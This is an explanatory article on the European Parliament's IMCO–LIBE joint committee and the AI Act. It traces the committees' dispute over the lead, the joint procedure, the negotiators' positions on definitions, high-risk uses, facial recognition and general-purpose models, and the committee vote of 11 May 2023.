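# The European Parliament's IMCO–LIBE joint committee and the EU AI Act

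## What was the joint committee, and who sat on it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. It needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to become law. Two committees jointly led Parliament's work on it. IMCO, the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, deals with trade within the EU and consumer rights. LIBE, the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs, deals with fundamental rights, policing and migration. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist from IMCO, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal from LIBE, were the co-rapporteurs, the members who drafted Parliament's position and led its negotiations.

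"Joint committee" is shorthand for two existing committees, IMCO and LIBE, that met together, worked on one text and voted on it jointly. Parliament never set up a separate committee with its own members.

### The law and its route

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. In *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, Madiega (2021) described the four tiers in the Commission's proposal. The top tier was a few banned practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The second was high-risk systems, which companies could sell only under strict obligations. These were either safety components of products such as cars, lifts and medical devices, or systems for use in one of eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education, law enforcement and border control. The third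 tier, limited risk, included chatbots and deepfakes, which were subject only to transparency requirements. All other systems faced no new obligations. Madiega wrote in a later edition that the final law kept this scheme and added rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks.

A proposal of this kind goes first to committee, where members amend it and adopt a report. Under the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023), the committee could then decide, by a majority of its members, to open negotiations with the Council on the basis of that report. The decision went to the plenary, the sitting of the whole Parliament, where a large enough group of members could force a vote on it. The negotiations, called trilogues because the Commission also takes part, are meant to produce a provisional agreement. The committee accepts or rejects that agreement, and the plenary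 then normally approves or rejects the whole text in a single vote. If the Council approves the same wording, the proposal becomes law.

The AI Act's legislative process took a little over three years. The joint committee adopted its report on 11 May 2023, the plenary voted on amendments on 14 June, and trilogues began the same month. The committee approved the resulting deal on 13 February 2024. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206* lists the remaining dates as 13 March for the plenary, 21 May for the Council, 13 June for signature and 12 July for publication.

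### Seven months of argument over the lead

Parliament at first gave the file to IMCO alone, on 8 June 2021. IMCO was a natural choice because the Commission had modelled the law on EU product-safety rules. The committee made Benifei its rapporteur, and most political groups named members to follow the file. But Madiega's briefing of November 2021 still listed IMCO's responsibility as "provisional" because four other committees had objected.

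LIBE asked for a joint lead. The committees on Legal Affairs (JURI) and on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) each challenged IMCO for the lead outright, while Culture and Education (CULT) wanted the lesser status of associated committee. IMCO's chair, Anna Cavazzini, wrote to the head of the Conference of Committee Chairs to defend her committee's sole lead, and talks among the committees produced no agreement. On 8 October the Conference of Committee Chairs recommended that IMCO and JURI share the lead. LIBE would have become an associated committee, according to the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021), IMCO's minutes for 1 December. A week after the recommendation, the German news outlet Table.Media reported in *AI regulation* (2021) that the supposed solution seemed to be rekindling the conflict.

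The Conference of Presidents, where the leaders of the political groups sit, made the final decision. On 1 December 2021 it kept IMCO and replaced JURI with LIBE. The European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), IMCO's minutes for the following January, records the outcome without reasons. LIBE's claim is easy to understand, since the proposal covered facial recognition by police, law enforcement, asylum and border control. But the committee chairs and the group leaders had applied the same rule to the same text within eight weeks and chosen different partners for IMCO, so the wording of the rule is unlikely to have settled the matter.

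Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP who sat on JURI, was "somewhat unhappy", according to *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from the German internet industry association eco.

Table.Media put the length of the dispute at seven months, which is right counting from the Commission's proposal; counting from the referral to IMCO, it was just under six. Parliament lost this time while the Council worked on the proposal. The Council's bodies had discussed it six times by mid-October 2021, according to EUR-Lex, and the Slovenian presidency of the Council already had a compromise text covering the first seven articles two days before Parliament settled on its lead committees. The delay became a standing example of what to avoid, and Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) opened with it. The committees quarrelled again in 2025 over amendments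 to the Act. MLex's *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* reported that this dispute ended with the same joint lead.

### What Rule 58 required

The joint committee procedure was Rule 58 in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term and is now Rule 59. The Conference of Presidents could apply it only if the matter was of major importance and fell "indissociably" within the competences of several committees, so that the text could not be divided among them.

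Under the procedure, the rapporteurs of the committees had to write a single draft report. The committees examined it in joint meetings, with both chairs presiding, and held one joint vote. At every stage they could use the rights of a lead committee only by acting together, so neither IMCO nor LIBE could have opened negotiations with the Council alone. They could also set up working groups to prepare meetings and votes.

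The two committees' votes were counted together, and neither committee had a veto. LIBE was much larger, with just under 70 full members to IMCO's 45, so a majority could in principle form with most of IMCO on the losing side.

Under Rule 57, the associated committee procedure, one committee (here, a pair) was in charge and others had a protected share of the text. The committees agreed a timetable, and their rapporteurs had to keep each other informed and try to agree on wording. An associated committee had the most power over passages within what the rule called its exclusive competence. The lead committee had to accept its amendments to those passages without a vote, and if the lead committee refused, the associated committee could take them straight to the plenary. On shared passages, the lead committee could vote the amendments down, but the associated committee could table them again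 in plenary.

For the AI Act the group leaders handed out these rights unevenly:

- JURI received exclusive and shared competences under what IMCO's minutes call "Rule 57+", a label that Rule 57 itself does not define. Its exclusive areas included transparency requirements and human oversight of AI systems, as Table.Media's *AI regulation Parliament wants to process dossier in a rush* (2022) reported, and eco's newsletter adds codes of conduct.
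- ITRE also received exclusive and shared competences.
- CULT received shared competences only.
- The committees on the environment (ENVI) and on transport (TRAN) had no special status. They could send an opinion or amendments to the joint committee, and their chairs and rapporteurs could attend its meetings as advisers, but they had no right to table amendments in plenary.

JURI lost the lead but kept the greater say over a few articles. Voss wrote its opinion, which the committee issued on 12 September 2022. ITRE had issued its opinion, written by the Bulgarian EPP member Eva Maydell, three months earlier. Marcel Kolaja of the Greens was rapporteur for CULT, Susana Solís Pérez of the liberal Renew group for ENVI, and the socialist Josianne Cutajar for TRAN.

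### Chairs, full members and substitutes

Cavazzini, a German Green, chaired IMCO, which re-elected her by acclamation on the morning of the first joint meeting. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish socialist, chaired LIBE. They presided over the joint meetings together, opening and closing the debates. Neither was a rapporteur or negotiated for a political group on the AI Act. Cavazzini's largest recorded role was her unsuccessful attempt to keep IMCO as the sole lead committee.

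Every committee has full members and substitutes. A substitute is a permanent deputy who may attend, speak and even serve as rapporteur, but who votes only when a full member of the same political group is absent. A member's role on the AI Act depended on whether their group had given them the file, and at least six of the fourteen people who negotiated the law for their groups were substitutes. Tudorache was a substitute on LIBE, so he could in principle have written half of the report and then had no vote on it. The attendance list in the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) for a meeting on 26 October also includes Petar Vitanov, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kosma Złotowski as substitutes. The list for the first joint meeting, in the European Parliament's *Minuti* (2022), adds Voss and Rob Rooken.

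### The negotiators

A political group that does not hold the rapporteurship names a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for it. Because two committees led the work, each of the seven groups had two negotiators, one per committee. The socialists and the liberals, who had the co-rapporteurs, therefore also appear below with a shadow rapporteur.

| Political group | IMCO | LIBE |
|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | Deirdre Clune | Axel Voss |
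| S&D (socialists) | **Brando Benifei, co-rapporteur** | Petar Vitanov |
| Renew (liberals) | Svenja Hahn | **Dragoș Tudorache, co-rapporteur** |
| Greens/EFA | Kim van Sparrentak | Sergey Lagodinsky |
| ECR (conservatives) | Kosma Złotowski | Rob Rooken |
| ID (far right) | Jean-Lin Lacapelle | Jaak Madison |
| The Left | Kateřina Konečná | Cornelia Ernst |

The names come from Madiega's later edition, which lists the shadow rapporteurs by group, not by committee. Minutes of the committees' meetings show which committee ten of the fourteen negotiators sat on. The other four (Voss, Rooken, Madison and Ernst) are listed here under LIBE because the other negotiator from each one's group sat on IMCO. Parltrack's *Shadow reports of Jaak MADISON related to 2021/0106(COD)*, an entry in an independent database of Parliament's records, confirms Madison's role.

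It is unclear when Voss formally took over as the EPP's shadow rapporteur for LIBE. He spoke at the first joint meeting in January 2022, directly after Clune, and tabled amendments in the joint committee in June. But Lena Düpont spoke for the EPP from LIBE that March, and Emil Radev did so in October. Unusually, Voss was also JURI's rapporteur, so he could shape the law's transparency articles through JURI's exclusive rights and then negotiate the rest as a shadow rapporteur.

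### The meetings

The joint committee first met on 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission's proposal. Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible, presented the text and took questions for two and a half hours. Attendance was good, with 46 full members, counting the chairs and vice-chairs, and 12 substitutes. Fifteen members spoke, twelve of whom are in the table above. IMCO's practice favoured this, because its group coordinators had limited debates on reports to one speaker per group, usually the shadow rapporteur, to save time during the pandemic. By December 2021 the coordinators were already asking for more meeting time so that other members could speak.

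A three-hour public hearing followed on 21 March. Its guests, according to the European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2022), were:

- Stuart Russell, professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley
- Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology
- Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, who had also been rapporteur for the European Economic and Social Committee's opinion on the proposal
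- Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank
- Lukas Klingholz of Bitkom, the German digital industry's association
- Sarah Chander of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups

Kilian Gross spoke for the Commission. The panel included two scientists known for their warnings about advanced AI, an industry lobbyist, and a civil liberties campaigner, a fair sample of the pressures on the law. The minutes list the speakers but not their arguments, so they don't show whether the hearing changed anyone's mind. Only about twenty members attended, and IMCO's vice-chair Maria Grapini presided in Cavazzini's absence.

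The co-rapporteurs' single draft report is dated 20 April 2022 and runs to 161 pages. They presented it to the two committees on 11 May. Members had tabled some 3,000 amendments by the next debate, on 30 June. Benifei took the number as a sign of "how important this regulation is", according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe.

On 26 October the committees turned to compromise amendments, each meant to replace many rival amendments. The meeting lasted 46 minutes. Fourteen members attended and eight spoke. All the speakers except Radev were negotiators, and four of the eight were substitutes. The meeting was too short to work through 3,000 amendments, so the bargaining must have taken place elsewhere, among the co-rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs. It went on for another six months before the full membership voted.

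## What did the co-rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs want from the law?

### The co-rapporteurs

Benifei mainly wanted duties for the organisations that use AI and rights for the people affected by it. In the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, transcribed in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), he listed what he saw as the key points of Parliament's text. Companies and public authorities that used a high-risk system would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. Employers would have to discuss new AI systems with trade unions and inform the workers concerned. Citizens and consumers harmed by a system could demand an explanation, go to court or join a collective action. He also argued that facial recognition cameras had proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error but no proven benefit for public safety.

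Every group had bargained over the text by then, so the speech is better evidence of what Benifei cared about than of what he won by himself. The next day, his S&D Group claimed credit for much of the same list in *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*. It said employers would have to involve unions "with a view to reaching an agreement", which goes beyond informing them.

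Tudorache spoke more about making the law work. He wanted a definition of AI shared with the United States and other democracies, help for start-ups, and enforcement that avoided the mistakes the EU had made with its data protection law, the GDPR. But he was as blunt as Benifei about surveillance. "We don't want predictive policing in the European Union, full stop," he told the plenary, adding that China did such things.

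He came to the AI Act as chair of AIDA, Parliament's special committee on AI, which could make recommendations but not laws. Voss was its rapporteur. Voss's draft, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), came out three weeks before Parliament decided who would lead on the AI Act. He proposed a leading European AI research centre, with about €1 billion a year for ten years, and data centres that governments and industry would develop together. He also wanted "regulatory sandboxes", limited settings for companies to try out risky but promising AI. Another paragraph, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), called for a well-funded mechanism to supervise the enforcement of AI laws across the EU. The final version, a parliamentary resolution of 3 May 2022, warned that the EU had fallen behind in the race for technological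 leadership and urged it to set global standards for AI.

Several future negotiators of the AI Act had already set out their positions in amendments to Voss's draft. In the European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021), a Swedish edition of the amendments, Voss and other EPP members wanted to concentrate the research money in a single region. Benifei and fellow socialists preferred a network of centres and did not specify a sum. Tudorache and Hahn asked for sandboxes where companies could experiment without regulation, while members of The Left called sandboxes the industry lobby's main way to bring in high-risk AI.

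AIDA finished its work in March 2022, and Table.Media reported that its findings would feed into the AI Act. Tudorache returned to sandboxes and EU-level enforcement in his work on the law. He told the plenary that AIDA had left members better prepared than ever, and Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, said this preparation had made a compromise possible. Both spoke the day before a vote they wanted to win, and it is hard to trace any particular article of the Act to AIDA.

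### The draft report of April 2022

The joint draft, which the European Parliament published in April 2022, was deliberately incomplete. In their explanatory statement, Benifei and Tudorache wrote that it contained the points on which they "could easily agree".

The co-rapporteurs wanted to ban predictive policing. The Commission had classed software that estimates a person's risk of offending only as high-risk. The co-rapporteurs moved it to the list of banned practices because they thought it violated the presumption of innocence. The ban covered only predictions about individuals, so Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems* called it partial. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, a joint statement by campaign groups, objected that police could apparently still use software that predicts crime by neighbourhood. The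 groups argued that such software leads police to monitor poor and minority communities too heavily.

The co-rapporteurs also lengthened the list of high-risk uses. They added:

- systems for children that significantly affect their development
- systems that help decide who can get health or life insurance
- systems that sort emergency calls or rank emergency patients
- systems that parties, candidates or public authorities use to influence voters, and systems that count ballots
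- deepfakes of real people, and machine-written text that passes for human work, such as news articles and novels

They removed an exemption for small companies that build credit-scoring systems for their own use. They insisted that high-risk systems were not undesirable and that meeting the requirements would help such systems sell.

The Commission would be able to step in when an infringement affected at least three member states, including when national authorities had failed to act. A European AI Board would settle disputes between those authorities. People could complain to a national authority and seek a remedy. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which had lobbied for several of these changes, welcomed a new power for the Commission to inspect AI systems remotely and reverse-engineer them (ICCL 2022). Public authorities would have to list the high-risk systems they used in an EU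 database.

The co-rapporteurs also made a change that benefited business. The Commission's text had required "error-free" training data, and they made this an aim to pursue as far as possible.

The draft's omissions are the best guide to what the co-rapporteurs had not settled. It did not tighten the Commission's rules on facial recognition in public places, and AlgorithmWatch and its partners found no duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. But the draft told public authorities to register a summary of such an assessment, under an obligation "set out in this Regulation". This may be left over from an abandoned deal. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* reported that Benifei said at the committee debate of 11 May that he would ask for the assessment. The following spring, the groups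 agreed to require one from all users of high-risk systems, as Mangin reported in *‘AI Act’, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*.

The co-rapporteurs' positions on facial recognition are harder to interpret. The Socialists announced in May 2022 that they would propose a ban, but Tudorache put his name to one within weeks. The two co-rapporteurs may have disagreed about timing or wording, or Tudorache may have needed to persuade his group first.

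### What the shadow rapporteurs added

Tudorache signed several hundred of the roughly 3,000 amendments that followed, using them to argue for what he had been unable to put in the joint draft.

Voss thought the law was too cautious. He told the plenary that the Commission had promised in 2020 to build both an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust", but that only the second had survived, along with proposals often driven by fear. He wanted exemptions for small companies, the same rules in every member state, and an end to overlaps with other digital laws. *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, a set of slides by his head of office, Zenner, listed possible clashes with the GDPR, the EU's law on online platforms and its rules for machinery.

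Some of Axel Voss's amendments, collected in Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)*, were meant to make the law stricter. One would have extended the ban on manipulative AI to cases where nobody intended the harm. Another required companies to make their systems accessible to people with disabilities. The campaign groups had criticised the co-rapporteurs' draft on this point.

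Clune, the EPP's other negotiator, told the committees in May 2022 that industry and academics found some of the definitions complicated, and asked for a review. This one remark is limited evidence of what she wanted, but it fits her group's amendments.

Hahn and Tudorache belonged to the same liberal group and signed many of the same amendments, especially on policing, but they differed on rules for business. Parltrack's *363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes proposals for an internationally agreed definition of AI, an exemption for scientific research, and light duties for makers of general-purpose systems. None of these appears in Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*. As co-rapporteur, he was defending a draft with a broad definition and no advance exemptions, so he could hardly have signed them.

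Before working on the AI Act, Vitanov had been rapporteur for Parliament's October 2021 resolution on AI in criminal law, a non-binding text that called for a moratorium on police facial recognition and opposed software that predicts individuals' behaviour. His group's amendments to the Act also dealt with labour. Those listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a record of one Portuguese socialist's work on the file, would have protected the right to strike and collective bargaining from any side effects of the law. They also suggested a separate EU fund to help labour markets adjust to AI.

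Lagodinsky was the more active of the Greens in proposing amendments. Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 601 across several committees. He wanted the law to recognise harm to society, democracy and the environment as well as to individuals, including harm that builds up slowly or that no single company causes. In the legal affairs committee, he proposed making the Act a minimum standard so that countries could go further to protect people's rights, whereas Voss wanted a single set of rules with no national additions.

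Lagodinsky also tried to ban software that monitors people to catch rule-breaking, such as programs that watch students during online exams. Parliament's 2023 text classed exam monitoring as high-risk instead. He and Van Sparrentak, his partner on the file, jointly proposed rewriting the opening of Article 1, which sets out the law's purpose, according to a draft voting list published by Europe.Table (2023). Their group also asked for strict environmental requirements and compulsory fundamental rights assessments.

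Konečná and Ernst worked as a pair for The Left. On the same voting list, they proposed a new first paragraph for Article 1. Benifei and other socialists proposed a competing version, as did two liberals, Sophie in 't Veld and Michal Šimečka. Konečná had also used the transport committee to press for transparency about AI's environmental impact. In an amendment reproduced in Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)*, she asked developers and users to document the resources that any AI system consumes. Socialists and Greens made similar demands. Voss argued for lighter rules on environmental grounds, saying that industry needed AI to cut its emissions.

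The aims of the negotiators further right, Złotowski and Rooken for the ECR and Lacapelle and Madison for ID, are less clear. Evžen Tošenovský, an ECR member who did not negotiate the AI Act, had asked in AIDA for sandboxes that would let small companies test AI directly on the market. Tudorache told the plenary in June 2023 that all the political groups had agreed on the definition of AI and that there was "overwhelming consensus" among them on the rules for foundation models. If he was right, the ECR and ID had accepted at least those parts of the text.

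### The definition of AI

The law covers only systems that meet its definition of AI. The Commission had proposed a broad definition, backed by a list of techniques that included older statistical methods as well as machine learning. The co-rapporteurs' draft broadened it slightly. ICCL explained that they had removed the words "human-defined" so that a system that set its own objectives would also count. Tudorache warned in May 2022 that a narrow definition would leave gaps.

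Voss wanted to separate AI from "more classic software systems", and gave logistic regression as an example. Banks have long used this standard statistical technique to score borrowers, and its workings are fairly easy to inspect. An amendment signed by Leitão-Marques instead wrote statistical approaches, search and optimisation into the text. Under Voss's wording, a lender could have stayed outside the Act by using an older method, even if the effect on the applicant was the same. Voss would have replied that regulators can already see what the older method does.

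Euractiv journalist Luca Bertuzzi compared the groups' amendments in CEPA's *Europe's Artificial Intelligence Debate Heats Up* and wrote that the left wanted a general definition of AI that would not go out of date, while the EPP insisted on the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Hahn also wanted an internationally accepted definition. She and the EPP largely got what they wanted by spring 2023, when the groups had aligned the text with the OECD's wording. Tudorache, who had defended the broader definition a year earlier, presented the new one to the plenary as an achievement.

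### What counts as high-risk

The dispute over which uses to list as high-risk followed the usual left–right line. Conservatives, according to CEPA, wanted to take credit scoring and other uses off the list and let companies judge whether their systems posed a significant risk. They also wanted to lift some or all of the obligations where a company had reduced the risk by other means. One of Voss's amendments exempted systems that detect payment fraud. The Greens wanted to add software that recommends media content, along with systems used in health insurance, payments and debt collection.

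The case for self-assessment is that a fixed list catches harmless products. A spelling checker in a recruitment program, for instance, does not choose who gets the job. But the company making the judgement would save money by deciding its product was safe.

The Liberals and the EPP both wanted lower fines, and the conservatives asked for special treatment for small companies and for authorities to take intent, negligence and cooperation into account. The centre-left wanted higher fines, with no discount for a company's size or market share. But members on both sides favoured stronger powers of investigation at EU level. The Greens went furthest and wanted the EU's data protection supervisor to oversee large companies.

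### Facial recognition by police

The liberals who wanted lower fines sided with the left on surveillance. The Commission had proposed banning live facial recognition except to find victims and missing children, prevent an attack or another threat to life, or track down people suspected of serious crimes. Police would normally have needed approval from a judge or an independent authority for these uses.

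Hahn and Tudorache struck out the exceptions. They kept the Commission's warning that such systems can create "a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from joining protests, and concluded that the law should prohibit them. Lagodinsky had tabled much the same change in the legal affairs committee in March 2022. With the socialists also in favour, a majority looked set to back a ban, CEPA reported.

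Supporters of the exceptions could reply that a total ban would stop police from using the tool when the public most wants them to, such as when a child has been kidnapped. The campaign groups thought that identifying people in public was a disproportionate violation of their rights whatever the purpose, and they wanted the ban to cover recordings and private companies too. Voss did not propose changes to the introductory paragraphs in which the Commission explained its exceptions, so he evidently felt less need to change them than the liberals did.

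Voss and the liberals were close on one technical point. Unlocking a phone with one's face involves comparing the face with a single stored image, while a police camera compares each passer-by with a whole database. Hahn and Tudorache wanted the law to say that comparison with a single image was not remote identification, while Voss wanted to exempt it from the Act entirely.

### General-purpose systems

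The Commission had based its proposal on the purpose of each system. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose, but a model that can translate, write code and answer questions has no single purpose. If a company turned such a model into a recruitment tool, someone still had to be responsible.

In 2022 Hahn put most of the responsibility for compliance on the company that adapted the model. The original developer would have to meet only the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and pass on the information the second company needed to comply. Benifei and Tudorache refused to exempt general-purpose AI, but Open Future's *IMCO LIBE draft report* noted that their draft contained no amendments specifically about it. They proposed letting developers who could not meet their obligations share them with users by contract. Tudorache told the committees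 that developers of general-purpose systems "need not worry" about a regulatory burden. That is hard to reconcile with refusing to exempt them, unless he expected users to take on most of the obligations.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed the politics of the AI Act. Benifei called it "a wake-up call", and Tudorache admitted that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm". The socialists pressed for rules on generative AI.

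The business-minded right had its own reason to agree. Zenner argued in slides from 2024 that a law based only on purpose would have left the largest model developers, most of them American, without obligations, while their European customers would have faced heavy fines without the information they needed to comply. In his example, OpenAI supplies a model to the German software company SAP, which builds a recruitment tool that Hamburg's city hall then uses. Under the Commission's original approach, SAP and Hamburg would have carried the burden of complying, although only OpenAI knew how the model worked.

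## How did the members vote on 11 May 2023, and what had they agreed?

### The deal of 27 April

The political groups settled most of these arguments on 27 April 2023, two weeks before the committee vote. Their deal also covered procedure. All groups would have to support the compromise "without the possibility of tabling alternative amendments", a Parliament official said in Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Some 3,000 amendments were waiting, so without this rule the members probably could not have voted on the law in a single morning.

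The EPP won a partial exception because, Euractiv explained, it had a strong law enforcement wing. The group kept some freedom to challenge the rules on biometric identification, and in return it promised to avoid "key" votes, meaning ones that might threaten its support for the whole law. Euractiv expected it to challenge the limits on searching recordings, but it challenged the ban on live identification instead. On the eve of the committee vote, Benifei said the separate vote on biometric identification was on "a point that is not part of the compromise" (Agence Europe, *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*), but a month later he was much less relaxed about the EPP's freedom to disagree.

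The political groups were still trading concessions in the last days of negotiations. In mid-April someone had suggested banning AI tools for the general monitoring of private communications. The EPP objected, and the other groups dropped the idea. In exchange, the EPP accepted that police could run facial recognition on recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's prior approval.

The day before the committees voted, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) called the compromise "rickety".

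### What the text changed

The new definition of AI followed the OECD's. Data Protection Report's *The AI Act a step closer to the first law* (2023) quoted it: a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that can generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system's objectives could be explicit or implicit, which preserved the co-rapporteurs' position that a human need not have set them. But the definition named no techniques, so regulators and courts would have to settle the dispute over whether it covered older statistical methods.

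The rules on high-risk systems moved towards the conservatives' position. Under the Commission's proposal, any system on the list of sensitive uses was automatically high-risk. The committees' text added the condition that the system pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Whether the risk was significant would depend on how severe, intense, likely and lasting the harm might be, and on whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group.

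In return, the left got a longer list of high-risk systems. Centre-left members got the list to include the systems that recommend content on very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million users. At the Greens' request, AI that manages energy grids or water systems would count as high-risk if it posed a severe environmental risk. High-risk systems would also have to keep records of their environmental footprint.

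The text also included the fundamental rights assessment that Benifei had wanted. Agence Europe described it as a duty on suppliers, but Benifei said users would have to carry it out, judging the risk in the specific context of use.

The groups also agreed on how companies could check their systems for bias. To find out whether a system treats gay applicants or Muslims worse, a company may need data on sexual orientation or religion, which EU law protects closely. For high-risk systems, the text allowed a company to use such data only if it could not detect the bias with synthetic, anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted data. The company would have to process the data in a controlled environment, document its reasons and delete the data afterwards.

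The list of banned practices grew most. According to the press release on the vote, the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the committees added:

- live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, without the Commission's exceptions
- the same identification from recordings, except by law enforcement prosecuting serious crimes with judicial authorisation
- systems that sort people biometrically by characteristics such as race, religion or political orientation
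- predictive policing based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour
- emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education
- indiscriminate scraping of social media or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases

The word "location" addressed the campaigners' 2022 objection about predictions by neighbourhood. The groups also extended the ban on predictive policing to cover administrative as well as criminal offences. They had in mind the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which a flawed algorithm led the authorities to wrongly accuse thousands of families of fraud. They were more cautious about manipulative AI. Voss had tried to cover unintended harm, and some members pointed out that intent is difficult to prove, but the final text banned only "purposeful" manipulation.

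The campaigners did not get everything they wanted. In EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), Ella Jakubowska regretted the police exception for recordings. She also found it incoherent to ban emotion recognition as pseudo-science in four settings but allow it elsewhere. The remaining biometric uses would at least be classed as high-risk.

The Commission's proposal had not covered foundation models, and Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* (2023) describes the new duties for their developers as perhaps the most significant change. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, meet design and environmental requirements, and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models such as GPT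 would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content, design the models to prevent them from generating illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used to train them.

A developer that broke these rules could be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its annual worldwide turnover. Tudorache told Agence Europe that the negotiators had looked at the penalties in the EU's recent laws on online platforms and digital markets, and had tried to treat similar violations alike.

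Mangin's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* reports that some members had wanted to go further and ask for a separate law on general-purpose AI. Hahn was pleased that the compromise did not automatically put such models in the high-risk category. In ALDE Party's *Svenja Hahn liberals make mark on AI Act* (2023), she credited "liberal pressure" for the choice of quality standards instead, and said the compromise had avoided both "conservative" and "leftist aberrations".

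### The final vote

The committees voted in Strasbourg on the morning of 11 May. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) names everyone who took part in the final vote:

| Political group | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| S&D | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ECR | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ID | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
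| NI (no group) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **83** | **7** | **12** |

Parliament's press release and Agence Europe both give 84 votes in favour. Table.Media gave 83 the next day. None of them explains the extra vote. The list is the better source because it gives a name for every vote. The one-vote difference did not affect the result.

Nine of the fourteen negotiators voted for the text: Benifei, Tudorache, Clune, Vitanov, Hahn, Van Sparrentak, Złotowski, Rooken and Lacapelle. Tudorache was a substitute on LIBE but was able to vote on his own report. Konečná and Ernst voted against. Voss, Lagodinsky and Madison are not listed as voting. Voss and Lagodinsky were substitutes, so their absence is weak evidence of their views on the text. In the plenary debate on 13 June, Lagodinsky warmly defended the compromise, and Voss defended it too but complained that it was still unbalanced.

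### The members who broke ranks

Seven members from the EPP, Renew and the ECR's free-market wing withheld their support, and most of them sat on IMCO. Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, both Swedish members of the EPP, voted against, as did Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak in the ECR. Andreas Schwab, a German in the EPP, abstained, as did three Renew members: Andrus Ansip of Estonia, Dita Charanzová of the Czech Republic and Morten Løkkegaard of Denmark.

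The best evidence of the members' reasons is the plenary debate a month later, in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). By then members were arguing about the next vote, so their speeches may not fully explain why they voted as they did on 11 May.

Jurzyca objected to the law as a whole. In a written statement, he said that the EU invested far less in AI than the United States or China and should take more care over the quality of its rules. He preferred the British approach, which relied on principles such as fairness and transparency and, by his figures, cost a tenth as much. As an example of needless detail, he cited the duty on companies to look after their employees' understanding of AI.

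Ansip, a former vice-president of the Commission, opposed a total ban on live facial recognition and wanted to allow it with a court's permission, to prevent or solve especially serious crimes. He argued that nobody would develop the technology in Europe if nobody there could use it. Charanzová compared AI to a hammer, saying that the risk of hitting your fingers is no reason to ban hammers and stop building houses. She accepted that AI needed guidelines, and thought it could help to fight terrorism.

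Kokalari asked colleagues to let the police use AI in real time to stop terrorist attacks and child kidnappings. "We should protect our citizens, not terrorists," she said in Swedish. She also wanted a law that worked for Europe's digital development, but the only change she asked for was on police use.

Schwab abstained on the text in May, but in June he called it an exceptionally good compromise. He praised it for setting the same rules across the EU and for sparing medical technology, which already had its own rules, from double regulation. Facial recognition is the most likely reason he abstained, since he defended the EPP's exceptions in the same speech. Tobé and Løkkegaard did not speak in the debate.

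The far-right ID group split by nationality. Four French members voted in favour, while three Italians, a German and a Dane abstained. The Dane, Anders Vistisen, later told the plenary that earlier EU rules for technology companies had encouraged censorship and that he wanted stronger protection for free speech. In the ECR, Rooken said that he usually opposed EU legislation but supported this law because it protected people's rights. He opposed biometric identification in public even after the event, which was stricter than the text he had voted for.

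The Left was the only group with no votes in favour. Konečná thought the "significant risk" test would let dangerous systems escape the high-risk category. She argued that using AI to assess job applicants, dismiss workers or decide who gets an education was always high-risk. She also objected that employers could use AI to monitor workers without their consent. Ernst wanted a full ban on facial recognition, including on recordings, and refused to support any law that helped to "perfect" human rights violations at the EU's borders.

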